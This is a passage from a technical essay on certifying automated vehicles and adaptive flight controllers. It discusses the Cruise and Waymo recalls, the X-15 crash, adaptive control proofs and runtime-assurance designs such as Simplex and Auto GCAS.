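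The grid also applies to only one version of the car. An update can move a scenario from known and safe to unknown and unsafe even if nothing on the road has changed, and the developer will not find out until somebody tests the scenario again or a car encounters it in traffic.

### Cruise in San Francisco

The cars in the next two events did not have UN or EU approval. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and California issues separate permits for driverless operation. The events are therefore evidence about scenario testing in general, not about whether the UN and EU rules work.

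On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, pulled away from a traffic light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was crossing the road ahead against the signal. The Cruise car's software predicted that she would clear its lane, and the car kept accelerating. She cleared it, but oncoming traffic forced her to stop in the next lane, where the Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

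*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a reconstruction by a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, criticises the car's behaviour before and after the impact. The car tracked the woman until the Nissan hit her. It had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for the possibility of one. Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, the car was tracking her only intermittently, although she was just a few feet away.

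The phrase "competent and careful" doesn't settle whether such a driver would have avoided hitting her. The answer depends on which event the driver is assumed to react to. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The model driver in Regulation 157 needs 1.15 seconds to begin braking, so one who reacted only when she entered the lane could not have avoided the impact. But the Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. A model driver who reacted to that collision would have begun braking about 14 m before the point of impact, at a speed from which stopping takes about 7 m. In an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, doubted that reacting to the first collision would have been enough and judged that reasonable human drivers would probably have hit her.

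There is no such disagreement about the dragging, because Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. According to Exponent, the software that detects collisions and chooses the car's response used the positions of tracked objects just before the impact to work out where it had occurred. The woman was so low and so close to the car that the relevant lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car and concluded that the impact was to its side. The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed put after a frontal impact, but its response to a side impact was to move to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not recognise this as an acceptable place to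 stop.

Cruise's catalogue probably didn't include the whole sequence. According to Koopman, Cruise employees called tracking a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". But Cruise's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), describes the trigger more simply, as a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. In this case a Nissan had thrown the pedestrian there, but people also fall in the road without being hit, and a test engineer could easily have thought of that.

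Cruise had also designed a response to collisions with vulnerable people, and the failure of that response matters more here than the missing scenario. The software misclassified the collision, and the design allowed the car to move on the basis of that classification. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. If the rule had been to stay still after hitting anything that might be a person until somebody had checked, Cruise would not have needed to foresee how the woman came to be there.

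A catalogue of scenarios could still have exposed the fault, but only if the tests continued after the collision. A simulation that records a failure and stops at contact never reaches the point where the car drags someone. A simulation that gave the software the woman's exact position would not have exposed the fault either, because the car would have recognised a frontal impact. The map error also contributed, so testing every pair of conditions might not have produced the necessary combination.

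Exponent found no hardware or software fault, which makes this a fairly clear example of the insufficiencies that ISO 21448 addresses. Cruise recalled 950 units of its software and said that the car would have stayed stationary with an update. Its search for comparable cases, using past driving data and extensive simulation, took about three weeks because the circumstances were so rare. The prediction about the update was tested little on the road. Cruise had ceased operations by January 2025, when NHTSA's *Investigation* (2025) recorded that the regulator's inquiry was closed.

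### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses but sometimes drove on while the signals were still active.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive the car on to clear the way.

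Waymo had considered school buses, since its cars stopped for them, and the filing gives no sign that the cars failed to recognise them. The cars misjudged whether they were blocking the buses, and the software put clearing the way ahead of the duty to wait. The fault was therefore in how the cars responded, and an update to another part of the software had introduced it. The company does not explain why its tests before release missed the problem. The tests may have ended once the car had stopped, or included no bus that the software would treat as blocked.

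Change impact analysis, already difficult for conventional software, is harder for automated cars. When developers alter a prediction method, they may not know which scenarios the change could affect, so a safe approach is to rerun the whole catalogue. This helps only if each scenario lasts long enough for the new behaviour to appear.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. The company deployed a fix between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

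Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing school buses. The district complained that five came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo had offered reassurance about its software updates. Some of those cars may not yet have received the fix, but that can't explain an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US transport accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. To find this fault, a scenario test would have to allow for wrong answers from the assistant.

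Five other vehicles passed the bus that morning. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this. The comparison helps estimate risk, but the UN standard refers to competent and careful drivers, not to people who drive past a loading school bus.

### Learning from incidents after approval

Defenders of the method accept that no catalogue of scenarios is complete on the day of approval, but they argue that in-service reporting turns unknown scenarios into known ones. One car's mistake becomes a test for every later release, and a single update can correct the whole fleet, which is not how human drivers learn. OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and European parts suppliers, praised the UN texts for combining a high level of safety with room for innovation.

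Waymo's record partly supports this reply. No collision occurred in the eight weeks between the first known school-bus case and the end of the rollout. Waymo issued further recalls in 2026. In May, it reported that on faster roads its cars might slow for a flooded lane but not stop (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). In July, it reported that they might drive at speed into construction zones on freeways (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)). Waymo can add both situations to its tests.

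But floods, roadworks and school buses are not unusual. In the flood case, the car could detect the hazard and still respond inadequately. The recalls suggest that in-service reporting often uncovers familiar situations that the developer had not tested thoroughly enough, as well as ones nobody had imagined. More demanding tests before release might have found some of these problems.

When a company learns about faults from cars already in service, everyone on the road is exposed to those faults until they are fixed. Suppose an update creates a hazard that arises once in a million miles, and the company takes eight weeks to find and fix it. A fleet driving 3.5 million miles a week, about Waymo's pace in early 2026, would meet the hazard about 28 times. A larger fleet would gather evidence sooner, but it would also meet the hazard more often each week until the fault was fixed.

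Reporting also depends on companies being candid. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, though more than 100 employees knew of it by the morning after the crash. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later, saying that Cruise had not disclosed the manoeuvre. A regulator who relied on those reports would have recorded a different scenario, in which the car braked hard for a woman thrown into its path and then stopped.

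The UN working group is already considering amendments. A European Commission proposal dated 2 October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. These failures can happen because the cars share software, which also allows one report to lead to a correction for all of them. If each car learned separately on the road, a report from one would be much weaker evidence about the others.

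## Flight controllers that learn in the air

Aircraft flew with self-adjusting controllers decades before robotaxis existed. Engineers wanted these controllers because an aircraft's response to its controls changes with speed and altitude. A tail surface that pitches the nose sharply in thick air does almost nothing at the edge of space, so a controller needs a much higher gain there to produce the same response.

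### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. On the first two aircraft, the pilot selected the control gains. The third had the MH-96, a Honeywell controller that set the gains itself. It kept each gain close to the highest value the aircraft could take without oscillating, so the gain rose as the air thinned and was supposed to fall as the air thickened. It also switched on the small thrusters that steer the aircraft where the air is too thin for its control surfaces to work.

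The third aircraft flew 64 times without being lost. Electronic parts sometimes failed, but pilots generally did not notice, partly because the changing gains compensated for the faults. By the arithmetic used earlier for test miles, 64 flights without a loss establish, at 95% confidence, only that the loss rate was no worse than about one in 21 flights.

The next flight, on 15 November 1967, killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a NASA presentation by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the flight second by second. A minute after launch, an electric motor in a wingtip experiment began arcing, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights showed that the flight computer had malfunctioned, and the pitch and roll dampers disengaged. Adams had switched his main attitude instrument to a rarely used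 mode, and he later seems to have responded to it as if it were in its normal mode. Meanwhile the nose was drifting to the right. The aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, another NASA analysis.

Adams reported a spin. After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin upside down, in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

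Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate at or near its maximum gain. But the adaptive controller was only part of the cause. Nobody had required environmental tests of the wingtip experiment, because it did not count as critical to flight. Ground controllers had clear signs of trouble and could have aborted the mission, but they kept telling Adams that he was looking good. Adams also forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control of the thrusters. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. The caption to Edwards Air Force Base's photo *X-15 in flight* attributes the crash to "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller" and omits the other causes.

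*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the loss of the X-15 as the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The lack of other such accidents is weak evidence that adaptive control is safe, since few crewed vehicles have used it.

### Following a reference model

The MH-96 had no mathematical proof behind it. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) describes how lessons from early systems moved the field towards adaptive controllers with provable stability. The standard example is model reference adaptive control, the self-retuning design outlined earlier. An aircraft with one variable is enough to show how it works.

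Let *x* be the pitch rate, which changes according to

*x*′ = *ax* + *u*

The prime means "rate of change", *u* is the control input, and *a* is a number the engineer does not know. If *a* is positive, the aircraft is unstable and any small disturbance grows. The controller applies *u* = *kx* + *r*, where *r* is the pilot's command and *k* is a gain the controller can adjust. The reference model, *m*′ = −*m* + *r*, describes the designer's ideal response.

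If *k* were exactly −1 − *a*, the aircraft would obey the same equation as the model. Since *a* is unknown, the controller instead uses the error *e* = *x* − *m* and changes the gain by the rule

*k*′ = −*gex*

The adaptation gain *g* is a positive number that sets how fast the controller learns. If the aircraft pitches up faster than the model, *e* and *x* are both positive, so *k* falls and the control input pushes the pitch rate back down.

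The proof that this works uses a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It requires a quantity that measures how wrong the system is and that can never increase. Let *q* = *k* + 1 + *a*, which is the gap between the gain and its ideal value. Substituting the control into the aircraft's equation and subtracting the model gives *e*′ = −*e* + *qx*. A suitable quantity is

*V* = *e*²/2 + *q*²/(2*g*)

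Because *a* is constant, *q* changes at the same rate as *k*, so

*V*′ = *ee*′ + *qq*′/*g* = (−*e*² + *qex*) − *qex* = −*e*²

The designer chose that rule for *k* so that the terms containing the unknown *a* cancel. *V* never increases, so neither the error nor the gain can grow without bound. *V* also cannot fall below zero, so the total of *e*² over all future time cannot exceed the starting value of *V*. As long as the pilot's command stays within limits, the error can change only so fast. It therefore cannot keep returning in ever-shorter spikes and must shrink to zero.

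This result is strong because it holds for every value of *a* without any test flights. But it puts no limit on how large the error will become first, or how long it will last. Suppose *a* is 2, *k* starts at 0, *g* is 1, and the pilot commands nothing. A gust nudges the pitch rate to 0.01. In the equations, the pitch rate then climbs for three seconds to about 2, roughly two hundred times its initial value, before the gain is large enough to make the motion die away. A gust a hundred times weaker leads to the same peak about two seconds later. Raising *g* to 100 cuts the peak to 0.2, which is why designers are tempted to make their controllers learn quickly.

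In this example, the gain also settles near −4 instead of its ideal value of −3, because the controller learns from the error and stops adjusting the gain once the error is gone. To find the right value, it needs persistent excitation, meaning commands or disturbances that keep the aircraft moving in ways that provide information about the gain. These movements may be uncomfortable for passengers.

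### How the guarantee breaks

The proof assumes that the control surfaces respond instantly and the sensor is accurate. If the surfaces instead respond a twentieth of a second late, the example aircraft will oscillate with growing swings once *k* falls below about −30, which is well below −4. If the sensor also reads 0.1 too high, the controller can never remove the measured error completely, so *k* keeps falling, though ever more slowly. With *g* at 100, it reaches −30 after about half an hour.

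By then the measured error is only about 0.007. A pilot or engineer watching that error would see almost perfect tracking until shortly before the aircraft started to oscillate. The oscillation would make the gain fall faster, because the update rule treats the swings as more error to correct.

A small, bounded disturbance can cause an adaptive parameter to grow without limit, even while the control signal stays bounded. Nguyen (2018) calls this parameter drift in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*. Rohrs and colleagues had drawn attention to the wider problem in 1985. They simulated simple plants with some fast dynamics that the designer had left out of the model, and found that the standard adaptive algorithms could become unstable under a persistent disturbance or a command that oscillated at a frequency where the neglected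 dynamics made the controller reinforce errors instead of correcting them.

Their result showed that the Lyapunov proof's assumptions fail for real aircraft, which always have some delay, flexibility and sensor noise that the model omits. It did not show an error in the proof itself. A certifier who accepts the proof therefore also needs evidence of how much unmodeled delay, flexibility and noise the controller can tolerate.

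Engineers can strengthen the guarantee by stopping adaptation when the error is small, adding a term that pulls the gain back towards a safe value, or imposing fixed limits on the gain. Nguyen notes that such limits improve robustness but make the aircraft follow commands less well. The limits also depend on what the designer knew. In the example, keeping *k* between −10 and 0 would prevent the drift to −30. But if damaged hydraulics increased the delay to a fifth of a second, the aircraft would become unstable at about −6.6, inside the permitted range.

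### Neural networks in an F-15

In the mid-2000s, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme tested a much more ambitious adaptive controller on a modified F-15 fighter. NASA hoped such a controller would let a pilot keep flying after the aircraft was damaged or a control surface failed.

*Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, 2006) describes how the parts fitted together. A control law turned the pilot's inputs into a desired motion, and an inverse model calculated the control-surface movements that would produce it. A neural network then added a correction based on measurements of the aircraft's actual response. On an undamaged aircraft, the inverse model should be nearly right and the correction small. After damage, the inverse model no longer matches the aircraft, and the network has to learn to correct for the difference.

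In one set of flight tests, NASA simulated the damage by having the flight computers hold one stabilator, half of the horizontal tail, fixed. An F-15 moves both halves together to pitch and in opposite directions to roll, so with one half fixed, a command to pitch also makes the aircraft roll. Pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft, with the neural network's adaptation on and off. NASA's test team reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but that the aircraft became prone to pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections arrive late enough to make each swing worse.

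This mixed result matters because the engineers had chosen the kind of damage. They knew which surface would stick and could simulate it beforehand. Nguyen, who also cites the programme's pilot-induced oscillations, argues that engineers cannot fully develop adaptive control without considering the human in the loop. The pilot is also adapting, so if the network changes the aircraft's response while the pilot is still getting used to the previous one, testing either alone may miss the problem.

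The programme also tested NASA's Confidence Tool, which was designed to check the network during flight. It used the statistical spread of the network's weights to estimate how reliable the output was at that moment, without requiring the correct weights. Jacklin reported high confidence and small control errors when a simulated failure set the left stabilator two degrees off. This is encouraging, but the tool's main purpose would be to warn when the network had learned something wrong, and one successful adaptation is little evidence that it could.

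### Gaps in the evidence

In 2008, Jacklin compared adaptive controllers with the DO-178B software guidance and considered only six of the 25 topics on his list to be harder for adaptive software. Developers can document the source code, control its versions and qualify their tools in the usual way. The difficulties are in specifying what the controller should do and testing that it does it.

The first difficulty is writing requirements for behaviour that the controller has not yet learned. A requirement such as "keep the aircraft controllable after wing damage" is of little use to a tester unless it specifies how much damage, how quickly the controller must recover and how well the aircraft must then fly. Jacklin proposed new performance measures and shared benchmark simulations. He also suggested giving the controller a narrower job to make its requirements more specific. In the 2016 study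 for the FAA, Wilkinson and colleagues proposed starting from properties the whole aircraft must keep, such as stability and a maximum time to converge, and writing them as mathematical requirements. They gave their notional flight controller two basic requirements, that its parameters stay within ranges that guarantee stability and that its error converge to nearly zero in a finite time.

*Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues, York University, 2007) outlines an argument that an adaptive controller is at least as safe as a conventional one. The adaptive controller would have to behave essentially the same as the conventional one wherever the conventional one is safe, and also be safe in some situations where it is not. Engineers could check the first condition by running both controllers side by side, and the second by simulating a set of assumed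 kinds of damage.

Such an argument also has to show that the controller will not apply its damage response to a healthy aircraft. Suppose damage that a conventional controller cannot handle occurs once in 10 million flight hours, and adaptation would save half of the aircraft affected. The adaptive controller would then do more harm than good if it caused the loss of a healthy aircraft more than once in 20 million hours. Showing by testing alone that the loss rate was lower than this would take about 60 million hours without such a loss.

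Stability margins are also harder to establish for adaptive controllers. For a conventional controller, engineers calculate how much the gain or the delay could increase before the aircraft became unstable. In the earlier example, with a delay of a twentieth of a second, a fixed gain of −3 could increase tenfold, while a gain of −15 could only double. An adaptive controller changes its gain in flight. Engineers can calculate a margin for each value as if it were fixed, but those margins don't guarantee stability while the gain is changing. A Lyapunov proof can show that a system is stable without showing how close it is to instability.

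For this problem, Jacklin pointed to software that searches simulations for the combinations of conditions in which stability deteriorates fastest. He also described a method NASA developed for the X-38, an experimental crew return vehicle. It added small test movements to the controls and calculated the stability margins in flight from the response. This method accounts for anything the model left out because it measures the actual aircraft, but it can detect a poor margin only after the aircraft has reached it. Nguyen wrote in 2018 that NASA had proposed some initial measures in 2009, but that they still needed validation in simulations and flight tests. He also thought some of the available stability analyses were too conservative to be practical.

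The third gap is test coverage, and it is worse because engineers have no known correct output to test against. Jacklin suggested testing the learning algorithm separately on contrived aircraft models for which engineers know the right answer. Passing would show that the algorithm can learn correctly, at least under ideal conditions. He also discussed model checking, in which software explores every state a system can reach. This requires a finite number of states, so engineers would have to round the continuous values, and if they rounded too coarsely, they could miss the state that causes a crash.

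Wilkinson and colleagues relied more on formal proofs that cover whole ranges of parameters, and used the same mathematical models to work out the expected test results. To reduce how much must be verified, they also proposed that the controller use its newly learned values only when triggered, for example by a detected fault or a pilot's command, and otherwise behave as a fixed system. This leaves much less to verify for ordinary flights, but not for the emergencies that justify having the controller.

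Redundancy, a standard protection in aviation, is also harder to use with adaptive controllers. DO-178B advises developers to build some redundancy into safety-critical software, preferably as dissimilar programs like those described earlier. But Jacklin observed that two adaptive controllers could reach the same end state by different routes. They might differ along the way even when both were working correctly, so comparing them could not reliably reveal a failure.

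The last gap is the lack of proof that the controller will learn in time. A damaged aircraft may become unrecoverable within seconds, so a guarantee that the error will eventually vanish is not enough. Jacklin reported that engineers still balanced learning speed against oscillation by trial and error in simulation. He expected high-fidelity simulation to be part of any certification process, and wanted monitors to check the controller's performance in flight.

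Wilkinson and colleagues favoured designs with proven convergence, such as L1 adaptive control, which can in principle learn as fast as its hardware allows without becoming less robust. They also proposed letting the controller learn in the background before anything triggers it, giving it control gradually, and blocking updates when the aircraft's motion provides too little information to learn from. The designer would still have to state the assumptions behind each proof, and a monitor would check in flight that those assumptions held.

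Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2015), working as NASA contractors, identified gaps separately for each family of adaptive and intelligent algorithms. This division is sensible because a proof about a single gain does not carry over to a neural network with thousands of weights.

### Where adaptive controllers have flown

Adaptive control has been used outside the laboratory, but not under civil certification. Wilkinson and colleagues report that Boeing used it in production for the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. They also list military and experimental projects, including an F-111 with a shape-changing wing, a small unmanned F/A-18, and a small-scale airliner that NASA flew with L1 control.

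These exceptions show that adaptive controllers can work in flight, with real sensors and actuators. They are much weaker evidence that such controllers are safe enough for an airliner. A guided bomb makes one short flight, so its controller has little time to drift, and it carries nobody, so its buyer can accept a failure rate that no airline could. A small unmanned aircraft also has nobody on board who could be killed in a crash.

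Crewed testing has also resumed. According to the caption from Edwards Air Force Base, apparently from November 2016, the US Air Force Test Pilot School had recently validated a much more robust adaptive controller from the University of Illinois. The caption describes the controller as designed to adapt to any fly-by-wire aircraft, meaning one controlled through electronic signals, but gives no test conditions or results. Validation by a military test school is also not a civil certificate.

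Jacklin wrote in 2008 that the FAA had certified no adaptive flight controller for national airspace, apart from gain scheduling. In January 2018, Nguyen wrote that the same was true of commercial airspace and listed largely the same gaps as Jacklin. An adaptive controller may have been approved since then, but regulators' later policies give no sign of a settled route to approval. The FAA's roadmap calls for separate assurance methods for AI that learns in operation, and European guidance has so far concentrated on frozen models.

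The closest thing to an exception in Jacklin's paper is a civil autopilot that could recover an aircraft from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch when the pilot pressed a button. The recovery function was approved as part of the autopilot, a tool the pilot chooses to use, not as an automatic adaptive controller. Jacklin thought that pilot activation might allow certification at a less demanding safety level, and that such products could help build the case for more capable ones.

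### Uncertifiable, or only unfamiliar?

One view is that a controller that learns in flight cannot be certified, even in principle. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe current practice as requiring developers to fully specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. If certification requires this, a system built for unforeseen damage cannot qualify. Alexander and colleagues even define an adaptive system as one whose behaviour nobody can predict from its initial software, its recent inputs and the state of its hardware.

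This view has a real basis, but it is too broad if it covers every controller that learns. The rule *k*′ = −*gex* is fixed code, and it produces the same gains every time it is given the same starting point and history of inputs. The developer cannot know that history in advance, but the same is true of a conventional autopilot flying through turbulence. Developers establish that the autopilot will cope with all gusts up to a certain strength, and a proof about an adaptive controller can have the same form.

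The opposite view is that adaptive controllers lack only agreed evidence. Jacklin reports that some developers of airborne software believed existing methods could satisfy every part of DO-178B. He replied that a developer could certainly write the required documents, but that DO-178B gave no way to measure whether their contents were good enough. The FAA and its representatives have to judge that. They have no approved adaptive controller to compare with, and applicants will have no precedent to cite until one is approved.

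Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish between uses of adaptation, some of which are easier to certify than others. In an easy case, a system might estimate a parameter to improve fuel efficiency. Engineers can set a safe range for the estimate and have the system return to a fixed value if the estimate leaves that range. They would have to show that the sudden switch is harmless, but a wrong estimate within the range only wastes some fuel. If the estimate feeds a flight control law, however, an error within the permitted range can reduce stability, and switching back to the fixed value can also be dangerous.

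In the hardest cases, the controller directly rewrites its own control settings because the aircraft has changed drastically. Engineers may then be unable to set safe limits in advance or provide a fallback, because the original controller can no longer fly the aircraft. The safety claim may have to rest entirely on analysis done before the flight, which requires assumptions about how the aircraft could change.

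The second view is more convincing for limited adaptation with a usable fallback, because the remaining work, though difficult, consists of familiar kinds of proofs, tests and standards. For recovery from damage that nobody has characterised, the first view is closer to the truth, and better testing would not change that. Rushby's proposal protects a safe envelope around the controller instead of certifying what it learns, but the aircraft must still have a safe response available when the protection takes over.

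## Aircraft with a runtime monitor and a verified fallback

The protected envelope that Rushby proposed comes from Simplex, a software architecture associated with the computer scientist Lui Sha. Simplex was about twenty years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described it. The developer has to show that a simpler controller can take over in time whenever a learned or adaptive controller behaves badly, but doesn't have to show that the learned or adaptive controller always behaves well.

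### How Simplex works

Two controllers run in parallel. The complex one, which may be an unverified neural network, normally flies the aircraft. The other is a fallback, which engineers build with conservative methods and verify before flight. Several times a second, a runtime monitor predicts where the complex controller's next command would take the aircraft. If the fallback could still keep the aircraft safe from there, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

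Airliners already use a related arrangement. *Certified Control* (2021) explains that the Boeing 777 has a complex controller for performance and a secondary one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the simpler design's limits.

The monitor relies on the set of recoverable states. A state of the aircraft is admissible if it breaks no safety limit. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines a state as recoverable if the fallback, taking over at that moment, would keep every later state admissible. The recoverable set is usually smaller than the admissible one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. Its state is admissible because it has not hit anything yet, but it is not recoverable because no brakes could stop the car in time.

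The safety argument begins with the aircraft in a recoverable state. At each step, either the complex controller's command leads to another recoverable state, or the fallback takes over from the current state. The aircraft therefore never leaves the admissible set. This argument does not depend on how the complex controller works, so the developer can retrain it, or let it learn in flight, without repeating the proof. The controller's behaviour is bounded, but it may not be repeatable or traceable.

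This design is called runtime assurance because the safety claim depends on the monitor and the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues warn that designers still need some confidence in the main controller. Suppose the fallback fails in one takeover out of 10,000. If it has to take over once in 1,000 hours, the aircraft fails once in 10 million hours. If learning changes the main controller so that the fallback has to take over every hour, the aircraft fails once in 10,000 hours, even with the same monitor and fallback.

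One variant also relaxes the requirement that engineers verify the fallback in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced that verification with checks during operation. In their case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The proof still relies on a model of how the aircraft move.

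### A drone approaching a boundary

Suppose a drone flies at speed *v* towards a boundary it must not cross, and its fallback is to brake to a halt. It takes a time *t* for the monitor to react and the brakes to take effect, during which the drone covers a distance *vt*. It then slows at a rate *b* and stops after another *v*²/2*b*. The fallback must therefore take over when the distance to the boundary is no less than

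*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*b*

A drone flying towards the boundary at 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², needs 10 + 50 = 60 m to stop. If it is 40 m from the boundary, its state is admissible but not recoverable.

Now suppose that a heavier load or a damaged rotor halves the braking to 2 m/s². The drone then needs 10 + 100 = 110 m to stop, but the monitor still triggers the fallback at 60 m. Although the monitor and the fallback both work as verified, the drone crosses the boundary at about 14 m/s and stops 50 m beyond it.

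A designer could assume the weaker braking from the beginning, but this would reduce performance. In a field 200 m across, a drone that started at one edge at full speed could hold that speed for only 90 m before braking, instead of 140 m. Alternatively, the monitor could measure the braking in flight and move the switching point accordingly. The monitor would then be adapting too, so the certifier would have to determine how wrong its estimate could be. This is easier for one physical quantity than for a whole neural network, but the drone may have to brake before the monitor can make the estimate.

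The basic method works on real drones. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes outdoor tests in which a quadrotor stopped from over 100 km/h without crossing a virtual boundary, called a geofence.

### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16s since 2014, with a human pilot in the role of the unverified controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's path with the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

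In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. Around the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system (Auto GCAS) with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. It attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes, which implies that it could prevent almost three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The system reached the F-35 in 2019, and technicians were maintaining it for F-16s in March 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force photo caption *Airmen work on the life-saving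 automatic ground collision avoidance system*.

These rescues are strong evidence that a simple fallback can protect an aircraft from a controller whose behaviour nobody can specify. But to calculate how reliable the system is, a certifier would also need to know how many times it took over unnecessarily and how many crashes it should have prevented but did not. The task also suits a fallback unusually well, because the ground doesn't move and an undamaged F-16 can nearly always climb.

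### Machine-learned pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that can fly under the control of experimental software. In December 2022, in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, it became the first fighter to have its flight path controlled by machine-learned agents, according to the commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School (DefenseScoop, 2024). By September 2023 it had made 21 test flights. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph, according to Edwards Air Force Base, which would put them just over a second apart if that was their closing speed.

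During those flights the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. With conventional methods, engineers would have had to trace the effects of every change before the next flight. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the X-62A's "safety trip system" with letting the team update the agents and fly them again within hours. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin engineers later corrected and reloaded code for missile-evading agents within hours, in a campaign of more than 100 test points.

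The programme manager said the purpose was to show that the team could test such agents safely (Defense News, *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet*, 2024). He and the commandant declined to say how often the agents won. By the arithmetic used earlier for the X-15, 21 flights without a loss show only that the loss rate was no worse than about one in seven flights. This record supports a permit to experiment much better than it supports a certificate. To judge the safety trip system, an assessor would need to know how often it intervened and how much margin remained each time.

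Singletary and colleagues tested a different protection system, Guardrails, on the same aircraft in September 2024. They used a human pilot, whom they told to try to break the limits. Guardrails does not switch abruptly between controllers. It sends the aircraft a blend of two commands:

(1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × fallback's command, with *λ* = e^(−*βh*)

*h* measures how far the aircraft is from the edge of the recoverable set, and *β* sets how sharply the fallback's share falls as that distance grows. *λ* is close to 0 well inside the set, where the pilot flies normally, and rises to 1 at the edge, where the fallback has full control. The software calculates *h* in flight by simulating the fallback manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state and finding the smallest safety margin along the way. Engineers therefore don't have to map the whole recoverable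 set beforehand.

Over five flights and 14 test points, Guardrails kept the aircraft out of forbidden airspace and, in the altitude tests, between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the fallback. Giving the fallback more authority would have reduced the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control. A pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding substitute for a faulty AI controller, though software could issue rapid or strange commands that no human would.

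### The ASTM standard

The most detailed public guidance on this kind of design is ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. ASTM International, an American standards organisation, first issued it in 2017 and approved the current edition in July 2021. ASTM wrote the standard for uncrewed aircraft but says parts of it may also suit crewed ones.

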